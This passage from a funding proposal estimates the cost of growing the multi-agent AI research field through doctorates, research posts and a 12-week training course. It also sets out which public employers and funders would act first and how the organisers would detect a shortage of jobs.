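The low figure for a doctorate is the cost per student of Britain's 2019 AI centres, not adjusted for inflation. The high figure is based on the Future of Life Institute's *US China AI Governance PhD Fellowship*, which offers $40,000 a year, a $10,000 fund, and tuition and fees for five years. Tuition is assumed to be $20,000 a year. The total includes money that students would receive after the plan's fifth year. The institute is not taking applications this autumn while it reconsiders the fellowship, and the Cooperative AI Foundation has stopped paying living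 costs, so the doctorates would probably need a new funder.

The low figure for posts comes from the early-career track in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025*. Granted AI, a directory of grants, lists the track at up to £100,000 for 12 months of work, mainly by one person. The high figure is the British institute's top ordinary salary plus an assumed 50 per cent for offices, computing and other costs. The 333 years are the sum of the extra researchers at the end of each of the first four years (36, 69, 100 and 128), with each group paid for the following year.

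Posts account for about two-thirds of the low total and half of the high one. Spending less on them would be a mistake because the people trained would have nowhere to work. After the fifth year, the extra posts would still cost $21 million to $45 million a year, though public funders would pay less if some converts stayed in their old jobs or took jobs at companies.

The size of the field affects the total cost more than any of these prices do. The estimate pays for about 150 new full-time researchers, but the 150 people already in the field may together do only as much work as 25 full-time researchers. If so, the plan would increase the amount of research several times over rather than double it. Doubling that amount would take a plan a sixth of the size, costing about $11 million to $31 million. The Cooperative AI Foundation's current funding call, worth up to $10 million, is close to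 the bottom of that range. It would therefore be worth spending a few thousand dollars on a proper count of the field before funding the plan.

### Who would have to act first

A public employer should act first by setting aside money for posts. Ten guaranteed posts a year, or 50 by the end of the plan, would cover a third of the growth. Those 50 could be about three people in each of three bodies (an AI security institute, a competition authority and a financial regulator) in five or six countries. No single government has to commit to all 50, but at least one has to promise its share before the first course opens.

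A charity could make the promise more credible by agreeing to pay the salaries for a year if the government freezes hiring. For ten people, that would cost between $1.4 million and $2.9 million.

The next step is to pay for mentors' time, because universities and companies need notice to release staff for a day a week. The first course could then open in autumn 2027 with 60 places, the most that 30 mentors can supervise. It should favour professors, team leaders and others who could become mentors themselves. The course would grow to 80 places when there are 40 mentors, and the first new doctoral students would start in autumn 2028.

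Existing funders could help, but none of their schemes quite fits. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 research grants excluded educational projects, although it invited people with such ideas to get in touch. In Britain, ARIA's Scaling Trust programme is part of an initiative with nearly £50 million in funding, according to *ARIA Scaling Trust*. That is about the plan's low total. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes grants for open-source agents, tools and fundamental research. Applications are reviewed every quarter, and the next deadline is 31 October 2026. Such a grant could fund jobs for people who have finished the course, but teaching them would need separate funding.

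The earliest sign of failure would be too few jobs, and it would appear before anyone finished training. When each course opens, its organisers should count the multi-agent posts that employers have funded and expect to fill that year. A class of 80 needs 48 of these posts, so if employers have funded only 30, the organisers should admit 50 people.

Six months after each class finishes, the organisers should check how many of its members have research posts in the field. If the true rate is 60 per cent, there is only about a 1 in 40 chance that fewer than 40 out of 80 would have one. The list of vacancies would help to explain a result that low. If the posts are filled, the field has trained too many people. If they are still empty, the training is poor, the pay is too low, or employers want more experience than a 12-week course can provide.
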